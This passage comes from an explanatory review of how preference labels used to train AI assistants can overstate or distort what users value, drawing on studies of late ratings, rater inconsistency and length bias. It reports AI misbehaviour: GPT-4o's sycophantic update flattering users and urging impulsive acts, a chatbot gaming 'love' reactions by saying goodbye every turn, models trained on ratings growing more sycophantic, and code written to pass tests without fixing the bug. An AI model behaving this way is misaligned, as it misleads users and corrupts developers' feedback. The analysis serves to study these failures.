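| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The ratings given before the outcome were practically the same, so a developer relying on them would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot.

However, most of the raters in this research were simulated. Llama supplied all the training comparisons, and people only tested the finished chatbots. Liang and colleagues compared the simulated rater with the majority vote of 30 people in each of ten scenarios, and it matched every time. But a simulated rater that agreed with people only three times in four would still have about a 6% chance of matching all ten. The human participants spent no money of their own, and the researchers told them what to want.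 The benefit of hindsight was also partly built into the design, because true utility depends mainly on whether the product meets the requirement, which is what hindsight reveals.

Hindsight can fail even in this simple shop. One chatbot trained with it told a customer that only the $950 dishwasher had adjustable racks, when a $770 one had them too. A customer who buys the more expensive one will find that its racks adjust and have no complaint. A late rating reflects only the consequences the user notices, and people rarely find out about the option they didn't take.

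### The same idea with real users

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected late ratings from people using AI for their own purposes. They built BITE, a browser extension that asks for a rating after a conversation on a topic such as travel or shopping. If the user later opens an email on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation, the extension shows the conversation again and asks whether they would now rate it differently.

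Eight people used BITE for two weeks. They rated 71 of the 182 recorded conversations a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of those. One participant had relied on ChatGPT when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, and then learned that the policy had been repealed. Some ratings rose. Another participant raised the relevance and accuracy scores for a conversation about a school project after reading several papers.

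This is weak evidence for a general decline in trust. The result for trust was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), and none of the other four reported qualities changed significantly. With five independent tests and no real changes, the chance of at least one such result is about 23%. About 69% of the conversations concerned homework, and an email on a related topic doesn't prove that the user had acted on anything. Users also received a request for a second rating only after a triggering email, so the study can't separate the effect of consequences from the effects of time or of being asked again. The study does show that late ratings can be collected in ordinary use and that they often differ from the early ones.

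### When behaviour reveals impulse

Economists generally trust what people do over what they say. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that this approach fails when people act on impulse. Its example is a guest who empties a bowl of crisps at a party. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, even though the guest hopes someone will take the bowl away.

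They model a person scrolling through items online as two selves. The reflective self gets an average value $\bar v$ from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it wants another with probability $q$. The impulsive self takes another item with probability $p$ whether or not the reflective self has had enough. Every item also costs $W$, the value of doing something else. The expected number of items in a session is

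$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the expected benefit to the reflective self is

$$E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In both formulas, the left-hand term covers the part of the session the person wanted, and the right-hand term covers the part they couldn't resist. If $E[S]$ would be negative, the reflective self does not start a session.

Take $\bar v = 3$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.5$. With no impulsive self ($p = 0$), a session lasts 2 items and brings a benefit of 4. If the platform makes the content more worthwhile, so that $q$ rises to 0.8, sessions lengthen to 5 items and the benefit rises to 10. If it instead makes the content harder to put down, so that $p$ rises to 0.75, sessions also lengthen to 5 items, but the benefit falls to 1. We therefore can't tell from session length which change the platform made. If $p$ rises slightly above 0.8, the user quits, even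 though engagement was at its highest just before.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that, even without impulse, users can engage more with content while benefiting less from it, as when a series of instructional videos takes longer to teach less than one short video would. An assistant that needs ten messages to fix a problem it could have fixed in one would look engaging for the same reason.

The argument is theoretical, and a feed of videos differs from an assistant that people open with a task in mind. The argument probably applies least to someone who wants a spreadsheet formula and most to someone who wants company or reassurance. It also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. A critic could object that people describe themselves in surveys as more high-minded than they are, and that someone who asks for blunt criticism but abandons every assistant that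 offers it doesn't really want it. Data can show that the two selves disagree, but the developer must decide which one the assistant should serve.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

OpenAI had to make a decision of this kind in April 2025. It released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April and began withdrawing it on the 28th because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

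Among several changes, the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give to responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a small trial before release, users seemed to like the new model. Such trials track thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

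Users themselves gave the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so differences in taste between users and hired raters can't explain the episode. But the episode doesn't prove that the ratings caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI changed several things at once and gave only a provisional diagnosis.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar problem in thumbs data for Claude. Conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for instance by confirming a theory of persecution, received a higher share of thumbs-up than conversations in general. The share was well below average when users had visibly acted against their own values, often with signs of regret. But it was above average when users had come to believe something false, and most of those users expressed no regret. Learning the consequences of a conversation therefore corrects a user's rating only if the user recognises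 those consequences as bad.

### Considered judgment

A considered judgment is what someone would say about a response with enough time, information and calm. The developer can show users the conversation again days later and ask for their judgment, or pay reviewers to check the facts and discuss the response before deciding. OpenAI's expert testers provided a rough version of this kind of judgment. Considered judgments can cover harms that users never notice, such as a false belief they still hold.

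This candidate is also the slowest and most expensive, and the least like a purchase. The answer has no consequences for the user, so hypothetical bias may return, with users endorsing the response they feel they ought to want. Reviewers have their own tastes and may penalise a style that suits the user. Asking both the user and a reviewer at least shows where they disagree.

### Using several criteria together

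The labels could predict more than one criterion. In the PRISM-X study, ratings and behaviour agreed only weakly, which suggests that each might add something, but it is hard to decide what to do when they conflict.

Adding the two scores together is risky, though it is the obvious method, because popularity can make up for unhelpfulness. Suppose a flattering response scores 2 for how much users like it and −0.5 for helpfulness, while a plain one scores 0.5 on both. If each score has a weight of one half, the flattering response wins by 0.75 to 0.5. If the developer instead requires a helpfulness score of at least zero, and only then considers popularity, the plain response wins.

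*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a chatbot partly to attract "love" reactions from users, combining this score with others in a weighted sum. Users tend to give these reactions at the end of a conversation, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily optimised version, which sometimes said it every turn. The paper suggests optimising for love reactions only among responses that already score well for helpfulness. This should help if the helpfulness score is sound.

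Another way to combine criteria is to use a scarce, trustworthy one to check a plentiful one. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this for platforms, which have far more data on behaviour than on satisfaction. A platform can rely more on session length if changes that lengthen sessions also raise satisfaction in a small survey, and should rely on it less if satisfaction falls. They also suggest counting visitors, since longer sessions among fewer visitors are a sign of content that people find hard to stop using. The survey works much like a calibration sample, and as with kettles and toasters, its results for one kind of content may not hold for another.

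### A rule for choosing

The evidence supports a different main criterion for different tasks:

1. If someone can soon check whether the response worked, and the result depends mostly on the response, use task success.
2. If the result depends on other things too, but the user will learn how it turned out, use the user's rating after that.
3. If the user may never find out, or the response could change what they believe or want, use a considered judgment from both the user and an independent reviewer.

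Acceptance, return and payment can stand in for the main criterion on tasks where they agreed with it in a small sample. The second rule applies to the deposit email, so tenants would compare the two drafts after the landlord has replied.

A coding assistant mostly belongs under the first. Suppose a programmer asks for a fix to a function that drops the last row of every exported file. Raters prefer response A, which includes a long explanation, to response B, which is just the code. The developer can run both responses and compare the results, whereas a user choosing between two emails to a landlord can send only one. If B passes all of 20 tests and A passes 18, B is better by this criterion. The assistant shouldn't see the tests beforehand, or it may write code that passes them without fixing the function.

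When both responses pass the tests, the test results can't show which is better, so the developer can ask the people who maintain the code which version they would keep after working with it for a few weeks. Acceptance logs can provide more data once the developer knows how often accepted code passes the tests. If the programmer wanted to understand the bug as well as fix it, the explanation was part of the task and needs its own check.

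Emotional support belongs under the third rule. Suppose someone writes at midnight that a friend has ignored three messages and must hate them. Response A agrees that the friend is cruel and drafts a message ending the friendship. Response B offers sympathy, mentions other possible reasons for the silence and suggests waiting until morning. The user might well give A a thumbs-up, send its draft word for word and return the next night feeling worse, in which case thumbs, acceptance and return visits would all favour A.

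Instead, the developer could ask the user a week later which response they wish they had received and, with the user's permission, ask a reviewer with counselling experience to judge the same pair. The reviewer's view should count for more on whether A's claims about the friend had any basis, and the user's on whether the friendship was worth keeping. If someone is in danger, a response must meet a standard of immediate safety before any of these comparisons apply.

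Well-being over several months would be an even better criterion, but one response will rarely affect it measurably. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials in which sustained AI use had no discernible long-term benefit for psychosocial health or well-being. A developer can use such measures to compare whole versions of an assistant, but will still need the later judgments to correct labels on individual pairs.

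## Testing whether labels overstate or distort

A developer who has chosen a criterion can test labels directly by measuring it for a sample of labelled pairs and comparing the results with the labels. For the deposit email, that means finding tenants, waiting for their landlords to reply and asking the tenants which draft they now prefer. Easier tests can find other faults first, and some need only the labels the developer already has.

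| Test | Extra cost | Fault it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Show a rater the same pair again | 5–10% more labels | The rater has no stable preference |
| Swap the positions of the responses | None, if the repeats do it | The rater favours one side of the screen |
| Reword the prompt or the question | 15–25%, including repeats | The preference depends on wording |
| Compare labels with stated priorities | A short survey and some analysis | Raters may reward features they don't value |
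| Compare labels with the criterion | New data from users | Overstatement and distortion |

Ghafouri and colleagues estimated the percentages. Repeating, swapping and rewording all compare a rater's answers with the same rater's other answers. Someone who picks the long email every time, on either side of the screen and under any wording, passes all of these tests even if tenants barely care which draft they send. Stated priorities are also just statements, so detecting overstatement requires comparing the labels with the criterion.

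### Repeating and swapping

Suppose raters split 75 to 25 in favour of draft A. Perhaps every rater is unsure and picks A three times in four. Or perhaps 75 raters always pick A and 25 always pick B. The Bradley–Terry model gives a score gap of 1.1 in both cases, but repeating the pair tells them apart. A rater who picks A with probability $p$, independently each time, gives the same answer twice with probability

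$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which is 62.5% when $p$ is 0.75. Raters with fixed opinions give the same answer 100% of the time.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that the rater doesn't answer from memory. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 labelling job. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which gives only a rough score. If a rater's true self-agreement rate is 80%, the rate measured on 20 repeats will usually fall between 60% and 95%. That is enough to identify the worst raters but not to rank the others.

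A rater who always clicks the response on the left will pass a repeat test, so the repeats should also swap the two responses. Suppose A wins 80% of the time on the left and 60% on the right, which correspond to score gaps of 1.39 and 0.41. If being on the left adds a fixed amount to A's gap and being on the right subtracts the same amount, the preference for A is the average, 0.90, and the position effect is half the difference, 0.49.

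Position seems to have little effect on how people rank models, at least in *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), where participants ranked four models shown in random positions on the screen. They ranked the last model best 28.6% of the time, against the 25% expected by chance. When GPT-4o simulated the same participants and held its own conversations, it ranked the first model best 44.9% of the time and the last 7.2%. Developers who get labels from AI models therefore have much more reason to swap positions than those who get them from people.

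### What lies behind an unstable answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' answers into four types. A *non-attitude* is an answer a rater gives only because the task requires one, without having a preference. A *constructed preference* is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may change with the context. A *measurement artifact* comes from a fault in the process, such as a rater misreading the scale. A *genuine preference* reflects the rater's actual values or tastes, though these may not be fully settled.

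The type of response affects what the developer should do. The recommended remedies are to drop or down-weight non-attitudes, ask better questions where raters construct preferences, and repair the task where it produces artifacts. Only genuine preferences can be used for training unchanged.

The researchers applied these types to PRISM, a public dataset from 2023 in which people around the world rated AI responses from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases in which one person's ratings of an identical response, to the same prompt and from the same model, differed by at least 15 points. One person rated a standard reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as either balanced or evasive. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts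 and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

These numbers don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers looked only at cases where the ratings conflicted. They also classed the greeting as a non-attitude because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the scores. But PRISM participants often rated several responses side by side, and a plain greeting may look worse next to a friendlier one.

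The paper's wider estimate is that ratings conflicted in 136 of 683 closely matched pairs, or about 20%. Only 65 of those 136 pairs had identical responses, so some of the other conflicts may be reasonable reactions to real differences between the responses. A repeat test, in which every rater sees some identical pairs again, would give a cleaner estimate than either figure.

### Rewording the prompt or the question

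For rewording, Ghafouri and colleagues used a second dataset, *PluriHarms*. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) built it by having 100 people rate the harmfulness of each of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They deliberately included many borderline prompts on which they expected disagreement, so these judgments are probably less stable than most preference labels.

Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts and considered the two prompts in each pair equally harmful. Both prompts in one pair asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, but in different technical terms, and one rater scored them 100 and 0. Across the three pairs, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

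| Pair | Average rating of each version | Raters more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding reactor safety | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |

The averages are more informative than the individual swings because raters were about as unstable on both sets of prompts, but their swings cancelled out only on the app prompts. Hiring more raters would fix the instability on the app prompts, but not the 15-point shift that the wording caused in the average on the reactor prompts. A model trained on the reactor ratings could learn to react to the wording.

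This assumes that the reactor prompts are equivalent. One mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions suppressing automatic shutdown, and a rater might reasonably think one is worse. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. A developer running this test should have other people check the pairs first.

Preference labels can depend on how the question is asked as well as on the prompt. Participants in PRISM-X both rated and ranked the same four conversations in one sitting, and their highest-rated model was also their first-ranked model in only 68.8% of cases. Chance agreement would be 25%, so the answers contain plenty of information, but changing the answer format changed the favourite nearly a third of the time. If labels disagree with each other this often, a developer can't expect them to match a criterion every time, and some of the mismatch will come from instability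 rather than overstatement or distortion.

### Whether to remove inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters from the PluriHarms data flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and shifts the average rating by over 13 points, though both numbers look too high given the paper's own evidence. Such changes would mean that inconsistency biases the labels as well as making them noisier.

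The more consistent half of the raters rated prompts as 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. The overall average lies about midway between the two, so removing the less consistent half would raise it by only 6 or 7 points.

The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Drawing only from the consistent half of raters, instead of from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, 28 out of 150, but removing inconsistent raters accounts for only the 17, or about 11%. Some of those 17 prompts may be so close to 50 that any smaller pool of raters would have changed the verdict. The paper does not report how many verdicts changed with a random half of the raters.

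There is also a problem with how the paper measures inconsistency here. It doesn't use repeated items, because PluriHarms has none. It groups prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculates for each rater

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within a theme}}{\text{expected variance in random sets of the same rater's scores}}$$

But Li and colleagues generated prompts at every level of harm, so two prompts on the same theme can differ greatly. A rater who gives 15 to a question about research on self-harm and 95 to a request that encourages it has high variance within the theme, while a rater who gives both 95 has none. The formula therefore tends to treat raters who make careful distinctions as inconsistent and those who rate everything severely as consistent, which could explain at least part of the link between consistency and harsher ratings.

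Removing high scorers on this measure could therefore remove people with a real minority view. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal raters tended to rate prompts as less harmful, while people with more experience of online toxicity rated them as more harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues, however, found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency, so a filter probably wouldn't remove one demographic group. But permissive raters can still be a minority even if they differ in age and politics. In Li and colleagues' data, raters' traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings.

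Filtering out spammers, people who click through a task without doing it, carries a similar risk. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) reports that spammers are often less random than genuine raters on subjective questions. With most of the methods it tested, removing more raters narrowed the range of opinion without identifying spammers more accurately.

One alternative is to estimate a separate answer for each group of raters. In simulations, *NUTMEG* (2025) recovered the answers of both a majority and a minority this way, even though the minority supplied only a quarter as much data. Its accuracy for the minority fell by about 4% on average as spam rose from 0% to 25%. This approach requires knowing which raters belong together, and some items may have too few minority raters for the method to distinguish real disagreement from spam.

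It is safer to remove raters only when they contradict themselves on identical items, not because they disagree with others or use the whole scale. The developer can then compare the removed raters' labels with those of the raters kept. If the removed group was noticeably more permissive, or preferred shorter answers, the filter has changed whose preferences the labels represent. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves a reward model.

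### Shifts that many raters share

A rater who is exhausted both times they are asked may repeat the same wrong answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that raters under prolonged strain, for instance from working on distressing material, may come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but no data yet. Its evidence that raters are under strain comes mostly from content moderation, where people review violent or abusive posts.

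A small shift could matter. Suppose raters make 20% of labels in such a state, and the state raises their chance of picking the comforting response from 50% to 65%. Across all labels, the chance rises to 53%, which adds 0.12 to the score gap. More labels won't remove this shift, as with any error that most raters share.

Training can then magnify the shift. The odds of producing the comforting response rise by a factor of

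$$e^{0.12/\beta}$$

at the exact solution to the training objective. With $\beta = 1$ the factor is only 1.13. With 0.05, the value that Lambert cites from open-instruct, it is 11. Real training stops short of the exact solution, so the actual effect would probably be smaller.

A developer whose records include timestamps and rater identities can look for such shifts with almost no extra work. The signs would be preferences that drift during a session, or that change at the same time among people who work for the same vendor, even after accounting for changes in topic, instructions and the model that wrote the responses. The most direct of the paper's five predictions is that raters like unconditional comfort more as their total exposure to distressing content grows.

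The other predictions are about finished models. For example, extra emotional warmth should appear mainly in answers to distressed users and hardly at all in answers to neutral questions. These are weaker tests of the labels, because a company may have designed its assistant to behave that way.

Raters who share working conditions also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. In one of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between raters in the same group is 0.1. Together they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters, so a drift analysis that treats them as 1,000 will greatly understate the uncertainty. Repeating some items at the start and end of each shift would be a simple addition, since a rater whose answers to identical pairs move in one direction over the day is probably reacting to the work.

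### Comparing labels with stated priorities

If raters reward something they never said they wanted, the labels may be distorted. Chen and colleagues looked for this in PRISM, where participants had rated the importance of seven qualities, such as being factual, creative or safe, in a survey before talking to any model. The researchers measured stand-ins for those seven qualities in each response's text, along with five features the survey hadn't mentioned, including length and formatting.

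They compared only responses to the same prompt in the same conversation, and allowed for which model wrote each response and where it appeared on the screen. Some of the results, for an increase of one standard deviation in each feature:

| Feature | Stand-in for a surveyed quality? | Change in rating (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | Yes, helpfulness | +3.69 |
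| Refusals and disclaimers | No | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Yes, good writing | +1.58 |
| Words of caution | Yes, safety | +0.05 |

The five unmentioned features together explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven stand-ins.

The first comparison is weak evidence that people don't know what they want, because it used poor stand-ins for the qualities they ranked. On average, people who gave a quality higher priority gave no extra weight to its stand-in (0.00 points). But the stand-in for factuality, for example, was a count of numbers and capitalised words, which had almost no relation to how factual people thought a response was.

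The researchers therefore also measured each quality by how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the response. On this measure, people did reward what they had said they valued. Each additional standard deviation of stated priority raised the weight they gave the quality by 0.85 points on average. The result also held for specific qualities, so people who prioritised creativity, for example, favoured models that others saw as creative, beyond any preference for models that others saw as good in general.

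Both findings matter for a reward model because it learns from text and has no access to what raters perceived. Participants saw longer responses as more factual and as covering more viewpoints. If length accompanies information in the labelled responses, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and the assistant can later raise its score by adding words without adding information. This could happen even if the labels were sensible for the responses people rated.

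The length result doesn't prove distortion, however. The survey had no question about length, so participants couldn't say they wanted longer responses. PRISM also told its models to keep responses under 50 words, and an extra sentence is more likely to be useful in a response that short than in an 800-word one.

Participants' written comments predicted how much weight their ratings gave to length, but their relative priorities from the survey did not. People who asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, and people who asked for longer ones gave it more. This held even when using only comments from earlier conversations. A developer who suspects a particular distortion should therefore ask raters about that feature directly, with a question like "Would you have preferred this answer shorter?"

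A fixed penalty for length would still be too crude. The weight on length was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones, and it also rose with the length of the prompt. Some of this variation may reflect what users need, since complicated questions often require longer answers.

### When the stated priorities are at fault

Stated priorities are fairly stable. When PRISM-X participants saw descriptions they had written two years earlier of how they wanted an AI to behave, 92% agreed that the descriptions still reflected their preferences, although showing people their own words encourages them to agree. People can also describe a stable preference badly.

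Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested this with real money. They had 267 people choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The participants then made 13 new choices themselves. The researchers gave one copy of the AI model Claude a person's earlier choices and another the person's written instructions, and asked each to predict the new choices. Any of these decisions could determine the participant's bonus, so participants had a financial reason to choose honestly and write clearly.

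Claude correctly predicted 65% of the new choices with no information about the person, 71% when it saw the written instructions, and 74% when it saw earlier choices. Two earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy achieved with the instructions, as long as they came from the less obvious lottery pairs.

The weakness seems to lie in how people write instructions. When Claude wrote them from a person's 13 choices, another copy of Claude reached 73% using them. Participants were also poor at judging which method suited them. Excluding ties, only 56% let the better of the two agents choose for them, which isn't significantly better than guessing.

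The experiment suggests that when labels and written priorities disagree about a feature, the developer has reason to check that feature against the criterion and shouldn't assume that the labels are wrong. But lotteries are much simpler than AI responses, and a three-point difference is small. The experiment also doesn't show that unpaid labels are accurate, since these choices had consequences.

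### Ratings, bids and behaviour in PRISM-X

PRISM-X comes closest to testing AI ratings the way market researchers test purchase intentions. Two years after the original PRISM study, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of its participants, from 52 countries. Each participant talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary Llama model, and another was a Llama model with instructions describing the participant. The researchers had trained the other two on everyone's PRISM ratings, one of them in a way that adapted to each person.

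After each set of conversations, participants rated and ranked the models. They also stated the most they would pay, up to $10, for a week's subscription to each model in a hypothetical version of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak lottery. The researchers recorded which model participants wrote to first after seeing the opening responses, and how much they wrote to each one.

Participants' ratings and bids largely agreed, giving the same favourite 72.3% of the time. Compared with the ordinary model, participants bid on average $0.43 a week more for the personally adapted model, $0.33 more for the model trained on everyone's ratings, and $0.22 less for the model with written instructions.

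Because nobody paid, the bids can't show whether the ratings are too strong. If participants overstated every bid by a factor of 1.58, the median Atozou and colleagues found when researchers made no attempt to reduce hypothetical bias, the real premium for the adapted model would be about $0.27 a week. The order of the models would be the same, so the bids would appear to agree with the ratings just as well.

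Participants' favourite model according to explicit measures matched the favourite implied by their behaviour only about 30–39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This is weak evidence against the ratings because the behaviour is hard to interpret. People might write first to the model with the best opening response, or to the one that said something they wanted to correct. They might write more because they are enjoying a conversation or because the model keeps misunderstanding them. These signals take only a little of the participant's time, and they have the same weakness as session length on a video platform. The low agreement means that such signals can't replace ratings, but it doesn't establish which of the two is closer to what people value.

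The evidence on particular features is more useful. The length estimate uses only participants' choices among opening responses, because later messages also depend on how much the user writes. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. Between two otherwise similar responses, one that was 100 characters longer would be chosen about 61% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.45. The ordinary model's opening responses averaged 306 characters, so an extra 100 would make a typical response about a third longer.

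Part of the trained models' success also comes from their longer responses. When the researchers controlled for length, the advantage of the model trained on everyone's ratings shrank sharply, but the personally adapted model kept a significant lead over the ordinary model.

To measure sycophancy, the researchers had GPT-5.4 grade the conversations from 1 to 10 for unwarranted agreement, flattery and avoidance of disagreement. With length and three other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher. The increase for specificity was larger, at 4.88 points, so participants weren't simply rewarding flattery. But training on PRISM ratings had also strengthened sycophancy, a trait that people rate highly in the moment, making those models half a point more sycophantic than the others.

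This is stronger evidence of distortion than the length result. Extra length can improve an answer, but agreeing when the facts don't support it rarely does, and a reviewer making a considered judgment would probably mark it down. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers didn't vary sycophancy on its own, and sycophantic responses may also have been kinder in ways that the grades didn't separate from sycophancy.

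### Comparing labels with the criterion

To measure overstatement, the developer needs raters' labels and users' later choices for the same pairs. It helps to sort the pairs by how the two responses differ. With invented numbers for the deposit email:

| How the drafts differ | Raters who prefer the first | Tenants who prefer the first | Score gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First is more courteous, same length | 80% | 65% | 1.39 and 0.62 |
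| First is longer, equally courteous | 70% | 50% | 0.85 and 0 |

Raters' preference on courtesy runs in the same direction as tenants', but it is 2.2 times as strong. If raters overstated every preference by that factor, tenants would prefer the longer drafts 59% of the time. Tenants are indifferent to length, so the labels overstate the courtesy preference and distort the length preference. A developer needs around 240 tenants' choices to reliably distinguish 59% from 50%, and more after allowing for error in the other percentages.

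Tenants' gap on courtesy is smaller, perhaps either because they disagree with one another about courtesy more than raters do or because they choose more carelessly. Showing some tenants the same drafts again would help distinguish these explanations, since careless choosers will often contradict themselves.

No published study appears to have compared preference labels with the choices of people who had something real at stake. Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment comes closest. Early ratings in that experiment distorted the comparison between two chatbots by missing a real difference, but the shoppers spent no money of their own. The existing evidence gives developers good reason to check their labels for instability and for a bias towards flattery, but it does not provide a figure by which to shrink every score gap.

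## Measuring how strongly a response is preferred

A preference label usually records which response a rater chose, but not how much the choice mattered. Training that improves an assistant's answers to one prompt can make its answers to another worse, and developers can't judge whether the gain outweighs the loss if they know only which responses raters preferred.

### Why direction is not enough

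In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only which response is preferred can always find the best available model, however many labels it has. They consider two models that respond differently to only two prompts, with each model better on one of them. Two developers agree about which response is better for each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they want different models. Because their labels are identical, any method that learns only from the labels must give both developers the same model, which is the wrong model for one of them.

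An example with three prompts shows how large the mistake can be. The values below for the public service come from Whitfill and Slocum. The pharmacists' service is invented, and its users check every medical answer before acting on it, so an error does them little harm.

| Prompt | Better model | Value to a public service | Value to a pharmacists' service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question | A | 100 | 0.3 |
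| Spelling in a letter | B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Style of a poem | B | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Model B wins two prompts out of three for both services. But the public service should choose Model A, which is ahead by 99.6, and the pharmacists should choose Model B, which is ahead by 0.1.

The theorem matters mainly when training does not improve every response at once. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation pairs during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant on labels without a separate reward model. By the end, the assistant fitted the label worse than at the start on 27% of the pairs. This figure probably overestimates the real trade-offs, because some of those labels may have been mistakes, which a good training run should fit worse.

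A more serious objection is that the Bradley–Terry model estimates the size of the gap between two responses from how often raters disagree. Whitfill and Slocum reply that nearly everyone will reject a response with an obvious spelling mistake or one with dangerous medical advice, so both pairs get about the same gap. This seems right, because agreement measures how sure people are about which response is better, and they can be very sure even when the difference is trivial.

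They also point out that the dollar values in their data do not follow the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model. This is weaker evidence, because the model describes how often people choose A on a given pair, not how gaps should vary across thousands of different pairs.

The scores can be in any unit. Multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the ranking of models unchanged, so uniform overstatement does no harm here. Overstatement that varies between prompts can change the ranking. If the pharmacists overstated only the value of the medical answer, by 35%, Model A would appear to be worth 0.405 to them and Model B 0.4, and they would choose the wrong model.

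### The instruments

| Instrument | What the rater does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Graded label | Marks the choice as slightly or much better | The steps have no known size |
| Probability | Gives the chances of choosing A | Near-certain choices look alike |
| Willingness to pay | Names the most they would pay for the better response | Usually nobody pays |
| Response time | Nothing extra | Reading and carelessness also affect it |
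| Comparison of preferences | Says which of two preferences is stronger | Each answer requires reading two pairs |

### Graded labels

A grade for the strength of the preference is the easiest addition to a label. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes a dataset whose annotators used three grades. They chose "slightly better" for minor differences and matters of taste, "better" when one response was clearly better, and "much better" for larger differences.

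People seem more likely to repeat a preference that they first graded as strong. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, then repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same response again in 73.9% of the cases they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% of those they had marked "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the difference could be due to chance.

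*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a larger check on HelpSteer3, a later dataset with the same three grades. The researchers held out one annotator's judgment of a pair and kept only cases where the other annotators all preferred the same response. The held-out annotator chose that response 96.35% of the time when the others' average grade was close to "slightly better", and 100% of the time when it was higher.

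Those rates are far higher than people's agreement with themselves in the smaller study, probably partly because *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) removed outlying annotations and pairs with high disagreement.

Neither study shows how much bigger "much better" is than "slightly better". A developer might count them as 3 points and 1 point. In the public service example, Model A would then get 3 points for the medical answer and Model B would get 2 for its two minor improvements, so the developer would correctly choose Model A. But if Model B had four minor improvements, it would win by 4 points to 3, even though they would be worth only 0.8 in total, compared with 100 for the medical answer.

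People also use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators rated aesthetic quality from 1 to 5. Individual annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s they gave ranged from 10% to 81%. They were rating single items, but people who compare two responses probably also differ in what they mean by "much better".

A rater can say which of two preferences is stronger instead of scoring each on a scale. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) collected such judgments from GPT-4.1. Its instructions defined a strong preference as one where the chosen response is clearly better, which again measures certainty. A developer who wants to measure importance would have to ask which pair's rejected response would do more damage.

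### Juster's probability scale

Market researchers had a similar problem with questions about buying intentions, which sorted people into a few coarse groups. *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability* (Juster, 1966) tested whether asking for a probability would work better. In July 1964, the US Census Bureau asked a random sample of households about their buying intentions. A few days later, it asked the same households "what are the prospects that some member of your family will buy" a car.

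Households answered using a card numbered from 0 to 10, with a phrase and odds beside each number. For example, 8 was "very probable (8 in 10)". The odds ranged from 1 in 100 at 0 to 99 in 100 at 10, because hardly anything is certain.

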